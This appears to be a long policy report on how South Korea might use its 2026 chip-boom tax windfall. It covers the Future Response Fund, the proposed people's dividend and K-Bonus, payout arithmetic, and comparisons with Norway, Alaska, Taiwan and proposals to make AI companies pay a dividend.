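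Park Hong-keun answered that, after two years of rapid expansion, the government would reduce the growth of total spending to 9 percent, then 7 and then 5. Starting from the 825 trillion won budget for 2027, spending would still reach about 1,010 trillion won in 2030, and the plan does not free any money for a bad year. He also said the government had forecast revenue only for 2027 and 2028, so the plan does not yet deal with the years that worry the budget office.

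At the August forum, Lee Sang-min of the Center for Fiscal Reform argued that excess tax revenue comes from bad forecasts, so a fund that receives it rewards the government for forecasting badly, according to Financial News' *Criticism of the Future Response Fund as a "slush fund"* (2026). This applies to the 2026 money. For above-trend revenue the incentive is the reverse, because an optimistic budget forecast makes the fund larger. If the tax does not arrive, the government has planned projects with money it does not have.

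### Kim Yong-beom's departure

Kim offered his resignation on 31 August, and Lee accepted it the next day, a few hours before the government presented the budget that included the Future Response Fund. The presidential office at first gave no reason. iNews24 reported that opposition parties had been demanding his resignation over housing policy and the introduction of single-stock leveraged funds, which multiply the daily gain or loss of one company's shares.

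An official later described his departure as a routine change of staff to give economic policy new momentum, and said presidential aides usually stay 14 to 18 months. Pressian noted that doubts remained, because he offered to leave the day after a cabinet reshuffle and the president had no successor ready. There is no good evidence that he left because of the people's dividend. The proposal had been out of the headlines for weeks, and the government was about to adopt a fund based on much of his reasoning.

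On 29 August Kim had posted an apparent farewell on Facebook. He regretted not paying closer attention to how quickly and evenly policy results reached people, and wrote that the government should now focus on spreading the gains of growth.

Lee left the post empty for a month before promoting Ha Joon-kyung on 1 October. Ha had worked with Kim on trade talks, housing and industrial policy since the government took office. Segye Ilbo took the choice to mean that economic policy would continue, with more attention to inequality, housing, jobs and welfare.

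### How much of the May post the fund carries out

The fund follows Kim's advice to decide how to use the windfall before it arrives. It also fixes a flaw in his proposal, because measuring revenue against a trend line captures boom revenue whether or not the government forecast it correctly.

The fund carries out Kim's savings idea less fully. He pointed to Norway's long-term fund, but the South Korean government can spend its fund within a few years, and parliament drew on it for everyday programmes before it opened. Kim also suggested reducing the national debt, which the fund does only in the sense that the government will borrow less than planned.

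Of the five programmes Kim listed, help for young people is the closest match to the fund, and the education account overlaps with his plan to help people adapt to AI. The main projects announced in September did not include higher pensions, support for artists or a basic income for farming and fishing communities. Most of the money for growth industries goes to AI, chips and energy, which Kim also wanted to support, though he did not describe that as a dividend.

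The fund also doesn't entitle citizens to anything or give them a say in how the government invests the reserve. Kim's own list would have left out many people too, but he based it on what citizens had contributed. The government justified the fund by the growth it expects from the investments. If they fail, most citizens will have received very little from the boom.

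## The ruling party's K-Bonus proposal

Two days before parliament enacted the Future Response Fund, ruling party leader Kim Min-seok suggested using revenue from the boom to pay citizens directly, which the fund does not do. He wrote on X on 30 November 2026 that it was time to consider using excess tax revenue for "a people's dividend or K-Bonus" when real incomes are falling and domestic demand is weak. He did not say who would receive the money, how much or when, according to Kim Kyung-min's *"Chip Earnings as a People's Dividend"* (2026).

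### What Kim Min-seok asked for

Kim started from the Bank of Korea's estimate that households would end up with only 41 trillion of the boom's 576 trillion won. He wrote that the money now had to circulate, and that companies should reinvest their share while the government spent its share on living standards and future industries. Most of the post was about investment, and the K-Bonus took up one sentence.

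He had raised a similar idea before. In September he told parliament that he had suggested, at a Davos forum in China in June, that South Korea consider using the gains for a basic income. In the same speech he promised to oppose the Future Response Fund himself if the government treated it as pocket money, News Tomato reported. He also said the parties could adjust the fund's aims if the public agreed, which left open the possibility of a payment.

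Edaily ran the headline "Kim Yong-beom's people's dividend again?" The two proposals draw on the same source of money, but Kim Yong-beom wanted to share gains that he expected to last, and to do so whether or not households were struggling, while Kim Min-seok's post described a stimulus for hard times.

The two conditions in that post, excess tax revenue and weak household demand, occur together only in a lopsided boom like the one in 2026. In an ordinary boom, incomes rise and there is little need for a stimulus. Households would need more help in a chip slump, but there would be no excess revenue to pay for it. A K-Bonus that also paid out in a slump would have to draw on savings from good years, such as the fund's reserve.

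Kim defended the idea on the party's YouTube channel on 1 December, in remarks that the news site Insight reported two days later. The host asked whether he was planning election handouts or taking companies' profits. Kim said he was doing neither and had not settled on a single method. He argued that the state, and behind it the people, had contributed to the revenue from chips. He said he had "tried out" the concept of a people's dividend in addition to ordinary support for living costs, and wanted a debate about what else the government could do.

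This brought back Kim Yong-beom's argument from contribution, which fits poorly with the post from the day before. If citizens have earned a share, they should get it even when demand is strong. If the purpose is to revive demand, the government should pay people who will spend the money, and stop when demand recovers. Kim did not choose between these rationales, so it is unclear what kind of payment he wants.

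Kwon Chil-seung, the party's policy chief, said on 3 December that Kim's remarks reflected "concern that the trickle-down effect is not working properly", as quoted in *Chip boom, shrinking incomes*. Two conglomerates were producing most of the growth in tax revenue, and Kwon wanted the government to examine why so little of it reached ordinary households. He hinted at a supplementary budget and said the government had discretion over about 20 percent of the Future Response Fund.

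### Household incomes and demand in late 2026

The figures behind the proposal show weak household finances, though some of them look worse than they are.

| Indicator | Latest figure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Household income, third quarter | +0.8% | A year earlier |
| Real household income, third quarter | −2.1% | A year earlier |
| Retail sales, October | −4.2% | Previous month; steepest fall since July 2020 |
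| Employment, October | +139,000 people | A year earlier; the average gain in 2025 was 193,000 |
| Youth employment | Down for 49 months in a row | A year earlier |

The first two rows imply that prices rose about 3 percent over the year, so households had slightly more money but could buy less with it. For someone living on 2.5 million won a month, a 2.1 percent loss of purchasing power is about 52,000 won a month.

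Part of the fall may come from the comparison with 2025. The government started paying its consumption coupons that July, which probably raised measured household income in the third quarter. Without a similar payment a year later, income growth would have looked weak even if wages had kept pace with prices. A K-Bonus would likewise raise incomes in the quarter when people receive it and lower the growth rate a year later.

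October's retail figure also calls for some caution. Chuseok, the autumn holiday, fell in late September in 2026, so families did their holiday shopping before October. Statisticians cannot fully adjust for a holiday whose date changes. A second bad month would be much stronger evidence.

The decline in youth employment has lasted longest, but it is the weakest argument for a cash payment. It started in the autumn of 2022, well before the chip boom, and partly reflects the shrinking number of young South Koreans. A single payment to everyone would do little for a graduate who cannot find a first job.

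### What different totals would pay

The most often quoted estimate of the K-Bonus, about 153,000 won per person, comes from analysts, not from Kim Min-seok. They divided a fifth of the fund's planned 2027 spending of 38.97 trillion won, or about 7.8 trillion won, by the population of 51 million.

Each person receives more if the same money is split among fewer people. The table compares that total with some other amounts from the debate, in thousand won per person.

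| Total, trillion won | Everyone | Poorer half | Poorest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8 (a fifth of the fund's 2027 spending) | 153 | 306 | 765 |
| 13.5 (cost of the 2025 coupons) | 265 | 530 | 1,325 |
| 25.5 (Lee's 2021 basic-income plan, per year) | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| 40.4 (the most that 2026's excess revenue could add to the fund) | 792 | 1,584 | 3,961 |
| 129.2 (the fund's whole reserve) | 2,533 | 5,067 | 12,667 |

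At 153,000 won each, the K-Bonus would be smaller than the 2025 coupons. It would make up for about three months of lost purchasing power for the person on 2.5 million won a month. Adding 7.8 trillion won to households' 41 trillion would raise their share of the boom's extra income only from about 7 percent to 8.5 percent.

The reserve looks large enough for a generous payment only if the government pays it once. Paying everyone 500,000 won a year would use up the reserve in about five years, leaving nothing to cover a fall in tax revenue.

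Limiting the payment to the poorer half would double it, and would probably raise spending more per won, since poorer people tend to save less of what they receive. The drawback is a sharp cut-off. In the first row of the table, someone just below the median income would receive 306,000 won, while someone earning slightly more would get nothing. Paying a smaller amount to people near the cut-off would soften this, much as the 2025 coupons varied with income.

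### Why the 20 percent rule does not cover a new payment

The analysts reached their figure of 7.8 trillion won by assuming that the government could redirect a fifth of the fund's spending without parliament's approval. Rhie Sang-min, a senior research fellow at the Fiscal Reform Institute, rejected that assumption. The rule lets the government adjust programmes already in the spending plan, and the 2027 plan contains no payment to all citizens.

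If the plan gives a scholarship programme 1 trillion won, the government can raise or cut that by 20 percent, to 1.2 trillion or 800 billion. Kwon was right that this gives the government some discretion over the fund, but it cannot start a K-Bonus this way, because a percentage increase adds no money to a programme that has none in the plan.

The government could try to approximate the K-Bonus by enlarging existing benefits. Its September plan for the fund contained about 6 trillion won in cash-like support, according to Financial News' *6 Trillion Won in Cash-Like Support Programs Included in Future Response Fund* (2026). A fifth of that is 1.2 trillion won, or less than 24,000 won per South Korean, and it would go to people who already qualify for those programmes. Parliament has since moved several of the youth benefits out of the fund, so the amount is probably lower now.

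Rhie explained that the government can transfer the reserve to its general account, but then needs parliament's approval to spend it on a new programme. Lee Hee-kyung (2026) wrote in *Kim Min-seok Floats the K-Bonus, Then Takes a Step Back* that adding the payment to the main 2027 budget was close to physically impossible by 1 December, and described a supplementary budget in early 2027 as the theoretical option. The main budget passed on 2 December without a K-Bonus. It was 13.3 percent larger than the original 2026 budget, according to Korea Pro's *South Korea's 2027 budget aims to spread chip gains* (2026).

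The Democratic Party has a majority, so votes are not the main difficulty. But only the government can submit a supplementary budget, so Kim Min-seok needs the president's support. The National Finance Act also reserves such budgets for war, disaster, recession, mass unemployment or other major changes in conditions. Because the Bank of Korea forecasts 4.1 percent growth for 2027, the government would have to argue that falling household incomes count as a major change even in a booming economy.

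If President Lee agreed, the money could arrive quickly. He presented a supplementary budget on 2 April 2026, thirty-four days after war broke out in the Middle East (*Address by President Lee Jae Myung to the National Assembly*, 2026). The government began distributing relief payments for high oil prices on 27 April, according to the Asia Business Daily column *Will All Excess Tax Revenue Be Spent Through the Supplementary Budget?* The column argued that those payments should be an exception and that the revenue would be better used to repay government bonds.

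### Inflation against weak demand

In late November the Bank of Korea raised its benchmark interest rate to 3.25 percent, the third increase in the second half of the year. Park Choong-kwon, a spokesperson for the People Power Party, pointed out that the ruling party wanted to put money into the economy while the central bank was trying to restrain spending. He warned that ordinary people would pay through higher prices and interest.

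Kim Min-seok argues that households are already spending too little. Both descriptions can be true, since the interest rate applies to the whole economy, including the chip industry and the people who receive its bonuses and dividends. Higher oil prices can also push up inflation while leaving families with less to spend on other things. A payment aimed at poorer households would help with that squeeze but would not lower oil prices.

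How much this matters depends on the size of the payment. The estimates below assume that 20 to 40 percent of the money would become new spending, as with the COVID-19 relief payments, and that GDP is about 3,000 trillion won.

| Payment, trillion won | New spending, trillion won | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 7.8 | 1.6–3.1 | 0.05–0.1% |
| 40.4 | 8–16 | 0.3–0.5% |
| 129.2 | 26–52 | 0.9–1.7% |

Park's objection is weak if the payout is 7.8 trillion won, because so little extra spending would hardly change inflation. But this is also a problem for Kim's case, since a payout that small would not revive demand either. Paying out the reserve would noticeably raise demand, which would give the Bank of Korea a good reason to raise rates again. A family with a variable-rate loan of 100 million won would pay 250,000 won more a year for each quarter-point increase, so even moderate rate increases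 would offset part of what the family had received.

Jeong Jeom-sik, the opposition's floor leader, had made both complaints about the government's existing cash support on 2 November, saying that it did very little for investment and consumption and also fed inflation, according to Kim Min-ji (2026) in *Is the Future Response Fund's 104 Trillion Won Spare Money for the 2028 Election?* It is hard for both to be true of the same payment, because money that people save does little for shops but does not push up prices either. Jeong may have meant that the handouts were ineffective and that the wider budget was inflationary, which would be consistent.

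### Votes, debt and jobs

The opposition had been calling the Future Response Fund an election fund for weeks. On 29 November, Pressian reported, opposition leader Jang Dong-hyuk cited 52 economics and public finance scholars and demanded that the government scrap the fund. Kim Min-seok proposed cash payments the next day. The timing was poor for the ruling party, which was trying to show that the fund was a serious reserve.

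Jang replied that the ruling party wanted to scatter money because its ratings had fallen, and that people needed jobs, not dividends. His colleague Yoon Sang-hyun called the K-Bonus "chip populism" based on a temporary rise in revenue and wanted to invest the money in future growth (Song Gi-uk, 2026, *Yoon Sang-hyun: "The K-Bonus Is Chip Populism"*).

The timing does not fit the accusation of an electoral motive especially well, though nobody can rule one out. A payment in early 2027 would come more than a year before the next general election, in 2028. The suspicion would be stronger if the government waited or made the payment annual. Yoon's point that the revenue is temporary is also mainly an objection to an annual payment.

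Park also described the K-Bonus as a bill for future generations. The government is still borrowing, so it could issue fewer bonds if it didn't pay the bonus. In September the opposition put the yield on ten-year government bonds at 4.418 percent, according to Kim Min-ji's *People Power Party Says 162 Trillion Won Fund Is 'Lee's Reservoir'* (2026). At that rate, borrowing 7.8 trillion won costs about 345 billion won a year in interest, or some 6,800 won per person, until the state repays the debt. This cost is real but modest, and it applies equally to money the fund spends on hotels and scholarships.

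In the same September statement, opposition lawmakers listed supplementary budgets among the existing legal uses of surplus revenue. A K-Bonus passed through a supplementary budget would at least get the parliamentary vote they had asked for, unlike money the government moves within the fund.

Segye Ilbo and Edaily both published editorials against the idea, and Segye Ilbo warned of chronic "fiscal addiction". Electronic Times presented Kim's case alongside the view that a temporary increase in revenue should go toward future industries and keeping public finances sound.

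### Where the proposal stood on 6 December

President Lee does not appear to have taken a public position on the K-Bonus by 6 December. His office had distanced itself from Kim Yong-beom's post within a day, but it had less need to comment this time because Kim Min-seok speaks for the party. Lee has long supported basic income, which makes him a possible ally, though his government had just won a difficult vote on a fund it had justified on investment grounds.

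The K-Bonus proposal did not revive the arguments over share prices that followed the May post, and no prominent analyst seems to have blamed it for a market move. Kim Min-seok referred from the start to excess tax revenue rather than to returning excess profits, which gave investors less reason to fear a new levy.

The Democratic Party was still promoting the K-Bonus on 6 December. The party had not published a bill, an amount or a list of recipients, and the government had not announced a supplementary budget to pay for it.

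## Windfall funds and payouts in Norway, Alaska and Taiwan

Norway, Alaska and Taiwan have each tried one of the options in the Korean debate. Norway saves its oil revenue in a fund and spends roughly the fund's expected return. Alaska pays residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund. Taiwan, which exports chips like South Korea, has twice given everyone cash after collecting more tax than it had forecast.

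### Norway's oil fund

Norway, which Kim Yong-beom cited in his May post, pays no dividend to individuals from its oil fund. AsiaNews misleadingly described the fund as a way to redistribute oil revenue to the population. Under the Norwegian government's *Act relating to the Government Pension Fund* (2020), the fund's money can go only to the state budget, and only if parliament votes for the transfer. The fund also cannot have obligations to private parties, so no citizen can claim a share.

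Norway's government pays all its net income from oil and gas into the Government Pension Fund Global. This includes taxes on oil companies, income from the state's own stakes in oil fields, and dividends from the oil company Equinor. The central bank must invest the fund outside Norway.

A separate guideline limits parliament's withdrawals, which over time should match the fund's expected real return, or return after inflation. The government estimated this at 4 percent in 2001 and lowered the estimate to 3 percent from the 2018 budget, according to its *Fiscal policy in 2026*. The lower figure looks cautious, since the fund's real return after costs averaged 4.3 percent a year between 1998 and 2025, according to *Key figures* from NBIM, the part of the central bank that manages the fund.

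The fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). Three percent of that is 660 billion. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026) reported that the government proposed to spend 608.4 billion in 2027, which the government put at 2.7 percent of the fund. A budget deal on 25 November added 7.4 billion, for a total of 615.8 billion.

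The rule keeps spending much steadier than oil revenue. If Norway collects an extra 100 billion kroner from oil in one year, it can spend only about 3 billion more each year afterwards. The fund's value fell by 670 billion kroner in the third quarter of 2026, more than the planned withdrawal for all of 2027, but that lowers the 3 percent limit by only about 20 billion.

A long fall in share prices would be harder to absorb. In the first half of 2026 the fund earned 1,753 billion kroner on its investments and received only 89 billion in new money, according to NBIM's *The investments*. Norway's spending therefore depends more on world financial markets than on each year's oil production. If the fund lost 30 percent of its value, the 3 percent limit would drop to about 460 billion kroner, well below the amount in the 2027 budget. The government would have to adjust, but it could do so gradually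 because the guideline applies over time.

Norwegians receive the money through public services and lower taxes and fees. The 2027 withdrawal comes to about 110,000 kroner for each of the country's roughly 5.6 million people. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Budsjettavtalen* (2026), the November deal included a monthly public transport pass for 499 kroner in every county and a maximum nursery fee of 1,000 kroner. Oil money and ordinary taxes go into the same budget, so the transport pass can't be traced to either source.

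Norway's 3 percent rule would allow South Korea to spend about 6 trillion won a year from its 201.5 trillion won Future Response Fund, far less than the 39 trillion the fund will spend on projects in 2027. Spending 39 trillion every year under that rule would require a fund of 1,300 trillion won.

South Korea has been criticized for saving and borrowing at the same time. Under Norwegian law, the state may not borrow to pay for budget spending while the oil fund has money in it, apart from short-term exceptions.

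### Alaska's dividend

In the 1970s, Alaskan legislators quickly spent an oil windfall of nearly $900 million. Voters responded by creating the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil royalties. Since 1982 the state has paid residents a dividend from the fund's earnings. Children receive the same amount as adults, and most people qualify after living in Alaska for a year.

The dividend formula in Alaska law takes 21 percent of the fund's total net income over the past five years and divides half of that equally among residents. If the fund earned $22 billion over five years, 21 percent would be $4.62 billion, and half of that, $2.31 billion, would give each of 600,000 residents $3,850. The formula therefore pays out about half of an average year's income. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) describes the dividend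 as about 10 percent of average returns over five years, but the percentage applies to the five-year total.

The legislature no longer follows this formula. Since 2017 it has set the dividend in budget negotiations, according to the Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024).

| Year | Dividend | Energy relief | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1,403.83 | $298.17 | $1,702 |
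| 2025 | $1,000 | none | $1,000 |
| 2026 | $1,000 | $200 | $1,200 |

Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed a 2025 dividend of about $3,900 per person, close to what the formula would have paid. Legislators approved $1,000, the smallest dividend in the state's history after adjusting for inflation, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). The smaller payment left the state more than $1.7 billion for schools and other services. Alaskans argue about the dividend's size every year because each extra $100 per person takes about $60 million from the rest of the budget.

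The energy payments come from a different source than the dividend. In the Juneau Independent, Sabbatini attributed the extra $200 in 2026 to the Iran war, which pushed oil prices far above the forecast. The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) lists a single payment of $1,200 that includes both. The $200 is more like the K-Bonus than the dividend is, because it distributes one good year's revenue and creates no expectation of the same amount next year.

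### Whether the Alaskan dividend reduced work

Jones and Marinescu used the synthetic control method to study how Alaska's dividend affected employment. Chon used the same method to study the youth payments in Seongnam, but Alaska offers better evidence about a permanent dividend because its residents can expect a payment every year.

Jones and Marinescu used monthly American employment surveys from 1977 to 2015. For employment, they compared Alaska with a weighted mix of Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota, chosen to match Alaska before 1982. To see how often a gap appears by chance, they repeated the comparison 1,836 times with other states or other starting years.

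| Outcome, average for 1982–2014 | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people in work | +0.1 points | −3.0 to +3.3 points |
| Share working part-time | +1.8 points | +0.4 to +3.2 points |
| Share working or looking for work | +1.2 points | −1.9 to +4.2 points |
| Weekly hours of those in work | −0.8 | −1.8 to +0.2 |

The first two results are more reliable because the artificial state matched Alaska better on those measures. Part-time work rose by 17 percent, and most of the increase seems to have been among married women. Some people may have cut their hours because of the extra income, while others may have taken part-time jobs when they would otherwise not have worked. The study cannot separate these two effects.

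Jones and Marinescu suggest that two effects on employment offset each other. Earlier research on lottery winners implies that the extra income would lower employment by 1.7 percentage points because some people would work less. But Alaskans also spend the dividend in local shops and restaurants, which need more staff as a result, and studies of local spending imply that this raises employment by 1.0 point. Together, the estimates predict a net fall of 0.7 points.

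The employment data can't confirm this explanation, because the confidence interval includes no change, a fall of 0.7 points, and the full 1.7-point fall that would occur without any help from local spending. Jones and Marinescu found some indirect support in the pattern across industries. The estimated effect on employment was close to zero in businesses that serve local customers, but there were signs that people worked less in businesses that sell elsewhere. They call this evidence suggestive, which seems right.

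The long period is also a weakness. The study matched the states on at most five years of data and then compared them for more than three decades, during which many other things changed in Alaska. Alternative versions gave employment effects as high as 2.8 points, so the results don't depend on one choice of comparison states. The results make a large fall in employment unlikely at the amounts Alaska paid, which averaged about $3,900 a year per family. A dividend large enough to live on could have a different effect.

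### Taiwan's cash payments

Taiwan gave everyone NT$6,000 in 2023 and NT$10,000, about $330, in 2025. BIEN (2025) attributed the second payment partly to excess tax revenue and reported that legislators also cancelled a subsidy for Taipower, the state electricity company. At the May 2026 exchange rate, the second payment was worth about 490,000 won, three times the most often quoted estimate for the K-Bonus.

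The 2025 payment started as an amendment to a different plan. In April the government, led by the Democratic Progressive Party, proposed a special act worth up to NT$410 billion to help the economy cope with American tariffs. The opposition Kuomintang and its ally, the Taiwan People's Party, had a majority in the legislature. On 11 July they added the cash payment and raised the ceiling to NT$545 billion, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. The higher ceiling provided NT$135 billion and the cancelled Taipower subsidy another NT$100 billion, together almost the whole cost of the payment.

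Passing a law was an effective way around a reluctant cabinet. Taiwan's constitution doesn't let legislators add spending to a budget the cabinet has submitted, but they can authorise the spending by law. This law required the cabinet to submit a matching budget.

The cabinet could ask the legislature to reconsider the act, challenge it in the Constitutional Court or comply. Premier Cho Jung-tai dropped the first option on 29 July (TVBS News, *Premier drops veto threat against cash handout legislation*, 2025). Two days later the cabinet announced it would seek constitutional review instead (Ho, Su and colleagues, *Cabinet seeks constitutional review of special act*, 2025). By mid-August it had approved a new version of the act that kept the cash payment and raised the ceiling to NT$590 billion (Taipei Times, 2025).

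The two sides kept arguing about Taipower. On 29 August the legislature passed the revised act but rejected NT$20 billion for its power grid upgrades, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The special budget passed on 17 October with NT$236 billion for the payments, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan passes NT$550 billion economic resilience package* (2025). The government started the payments in November, through bank deposits, cash machines and post offices.

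The original act, as published on the website of Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs, allowed the government to fund the payment from earlier years' surpluses or by borrowing. Supporters could describe the payment as returning surplus tax to citizens, but the act did not guarantee that. If a government pays out a surplus and then borrows to replace it, its debt rises by as much as if it had borrowed for the payment.

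Taiwan's payments would have produced NT$47 billion to NT$94 billion in new spending if people used 20 to 40 percent of the money for extra purchases, as with COVID-19 relief. Those percentages come from studies of other payments, not from data on Taiwan's. The true effect could well be at the lower end because, unlike South Korea's consumption coupons, the cash had no expiry date and people could save it.

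### How South Korea compares

| | Norway | Alaska | Taiwan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the source of the windfall | The state | Mostly the state, which collects royalties | Private shareholders, for the most part | Private shareholders |
| How steady the money is | Oil revenue varies, withdrawals change slowly | Fund income is averaged in the formula, but the dividend changes with the budget | Irregular surpluses | Irregular, with large swings in chip profits |
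| What the government spends | The fund's expected return | Fund earnings, sometimes with extra oil revenue | The surplus itself | Boom revenue, with part kept in reserve |
| Who decides | Parliament, following a guideline | The legislature and governor, each year | The legislature, through a special act and budget | Parliament, though the government can change items by up to 20 percent |

South Korea gets its money in much the same way as Taiwan but wants to save part of it, as Norway does. The Future Response Fund is more cautious than paying out a whole surplus at once, but it is much less strict than Norway's fund because the government can spend the principal as well as the returns.

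The Korean fund is larger than Alaska's in total but far smaller per person than either oil fund. Alaska's was worth $83 billion in 2025, according to Fortune (2025), or roughly $135,000 per dividend recipient. South Korea's 201.5 trillion won is less than 4 million won per resident, about $2,700. Alaska's $1,000 dividends totaled around 0.7 percent of its fund. If South Korea paid out the same share, each person would get about 29,000 won a year.

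In Taiwan, legislators forced the government to make a payment it had opposed. A similar confrontation is unlikely in South Korea under President Lee, whose party controls parliament. Alaska's experience is more relevant if Korean politicians promise a yearly dividend. Legislators there cut a popular dividend far below the amount set by the legal formula, and a later Korean parliament could also reduce the dividend to pay for something else.

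### Are chip profits like oil?

The comparison with oil best supports saving, since oil and memory chip prices are both volatile. One reason for the rule, according to the Norwegian government's *Background*, is that many countries have had short resource booms followed by difficult adjustments. South Korea had a smaller version of the same problem when corporate tax receipts fell after 2022.

The clearest difference from Norway and Alaska is ownership. Their oil deposits or royalty rights belong to the public, so they don't need to show that citizens helped create the oil, whereas Samsung and SK hynix belong to their shareholders. Kim tried to give citizens a comparable claim by arguing that the whole nation had built the industrial base, but that doesn't make them owners of the companies, and it would be a weak basis for taking a share of profits as if the chips were public property.

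Oil also runs out. If a country has oil worth 1,000 billion won and sells 100 billion won's worth a year, it will have none left after ten years. If it has also spent the money, the next generation will have neither the oil nor the proceeds. Norway therefore puts the proceeds into a fund, which replaces the oil as an asset, and tries to spend only the return.

Selling memory chips doesn't use up a national resource the way selling oil does, but a chip company has to keep investing to make more. Suppose a chip plant costs 1 trillion won and lasts five years. The company has to invest 200 billion won a year just to replace it, and more if rivals develop better chips. If it stops investing, its income eventually disappears. If an oil company stops drilling, the country can still sell the remaining oil later.

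How much a government can safely tax an industry depends partly on how easily companies can move. Norway's top tax rate on oil profits is 78 percent, and companies still want to drill there because they can't move a Norwegian oil field to another country. A chipmaker can build its next plant abroad, so a rate that works for oil could reduce both investment and future tax revenue in South Korea. Existing plants are harder to move, which may tempt a government to tax them heavily once they are built, but companies would remember this when choosing where to build again.

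Part of the profit from the boom does resemble an oil windfall. When a shortage sharply raises memory prices, a company earns far more from a plant it had already decided to build, much as an oil producer gains when a war raises the oil price. If the company never expected that extra profit, taxing it would not necessarily have stopped the company from building the plant, though chipmakers do count on some good years to make up for slumps.

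Kim's own forecast weakens the case for copying Norway. He expected South Korea to earn excess profits year after year, whereas Norway built its fund on the assumption that oil revenue would end. If Kim is right, future South Koreans will have chip profits of their own and less need for savings from today's. Saving matters more if he is wrong and the boom is brief. Even then, South Korea's most urgent need would be a reserve it could spend within a few years during the next slump, and Norway's 3 percent rule would not allow such rapid spending.

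## Whether AI companies owe society a dividend

The public does not own chipmakers or AI developers the way Norwegians own their oil, so the argument that these companies owe society a dividend needs another basis. Kim Yong-beom offered one in May 2026. Politicians, economists and AI companies abroad have offered several others, often about very different companies.

### Commentary outside South Korea

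Foreign coverage of Kim's post was mostly about share prices, and few writers assessed the plan itself. The Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2026) did so in *AI Backlash Will Cost More Than a Dividend*. She thought the proposal might be premature and was certainly badly timed for the chipmakers, which still had to prove the boom would last, but she did not find the basic idea radical.

The rest of the column, which the Taipei Times reprinted, was about AI in general. Thorbecke argued that if the technology destroys as many jobs as its makers predict, a dividend will seem a small expense compared with the political backlash. That argument suits the United States better than South Korea. In a survey Thorbecke cited, half of Americans but only 16 percent of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI, and South Korean employment was still growing in late 2026.

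The news site Semafor compared Kim's idea with calls by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk for some kind of basic income funded by taxes on AI companies. The comparison is loose, since Kim proposed no new tax and was writing about chipmakers.

In June, US Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public should own half of the largest AI companies. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objected that the government would then have a reason never to let them fail. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that a regulator that owns shares in a company stops being neutral, according to Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI*. Kimball's point partly applies to South Korea too, because a government that relies on two chipmakers for much of its corporate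 tax has a strong reason to protect them, whether or not it pays a dividend.

### Chip suppliers and model developers

Samsung and SK hynix sell parts to the AI industry, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop the models that people use. News reports often call all five "AI companies", but they earn their money in different ways.

Suppose a developer collects 100 billion won from subscribers and spends 130 billion on computing, of which 40 billion pays for memory. The memory maker earns a profit of 25 billion won and owes about 6 billion in tax. The developer loses 30 billion and owes no corporate tax. Its investors cover the loss because they expect large profits later.

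The chipmakers already had huge profits, so Kim could discuss how to spend ordinary tax revenue. A young AI company may be worth a great deal but have no profit to tax, so the American plans mostly involve shares. Google is an exception because it earns large profits from advertising.

### Public investment and training data

Kim's claim that the whole nation built the industrial base is about chipmakers. The equivalent claim about developers concerns training data (the text, images and code from which a model learns). Sanders wrote in the New York Times that AI companies had taken the creative work of millions of people without permission or payment. *Democratising AI* (2023) made a milder version of the argument, describing shared profits as a way to acknowledge the human labour and creativity behind the models.

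One difficulty is that hardly anyone's contribution is worth much. If a model makes $10 billion a year in profit and 2 billion people wrote its training data, splitting all the profit among them would pay each person $5 a year. The model would work equally well without any one person's writing. Defenders of a levy can answer that the collection as a whole is valuable, and that no company could negotiate 2 billion licences. This is a good reason for developers to pay something, but it doesn't determine how much they should pay or explain why the money should go equally to the citizens of one country.

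Sanders's bill clearly has this problem. Its findings state that AI is built on humanity's knowledge and must benefit humanity, yet only Americans would receive the money. The bill would give a full share to an American who had never published anything but nothing to a South Korean novelist whose books helped train a model.

The argument from training data hardly applies to Samsung. Memory makers like Samsung do receive some of the data's value, since they can charge high prices only because people want to use the models. But power companies and data centre builders benefit in the same way, and few people think those companies owe the public a dividend for it.

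### Profits from scarcity

Some economists would tax AI profits for a reason that doesn't depend on who contributed to them. As with oil, a tax on unexpected profits from a shortage need not reduce what existing plants produce, though it could discourage chipmakers from building new ones.

This kind of profit is harder to identify at a developer. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion training a model, which then earns $4 billion a year for three years before rivals catch up. The model earns only $2 billion more than it cost, although the $4 billion in the third year looks like pure excess because the training is long finished. A 25 percent tax on each year's $4 billion would take $3 billion in total and turn the gain into a $1 billion loss. If the company could first deduct the cost of training, the tax would be $500 million and the model would still be worth building.

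Taxes on the use of AI raise money even from developers without profits, but they discourage use. If an answer costs 2 cents to produce and a customer values it at 3 cents, a 2-cent tax stops a sale that would have benefited both sides. Economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood have suggested studying taxes on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), they think a token tax might work while people remain the main consumers in the economy. If AI systems became major consumers, taxing chips and other computing hardware might work better, although it would distort investment.

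### Compensation for lost work

The case for compensating workers is strongest against AI developers and the companies that use their models to replace staff. Memory-chip makers are less directly responsible. The State of AI describes a scenario from an Anthropic working paper in which AI raises output by about a third but workers' total pay by only half a percent. Most people would then need to own capital or receive payments to share in the growth. However, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, call the nature, timing and size of AI's economic effects highly uncertain.

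An equal dividend is also a poor way to compensate people for losing their jobs. Sanders's office expects its plan to produce about $350 billion a year, which is roughly $1,000 for each American but would be $35,000 each if it went only to 10 million displaced workers.

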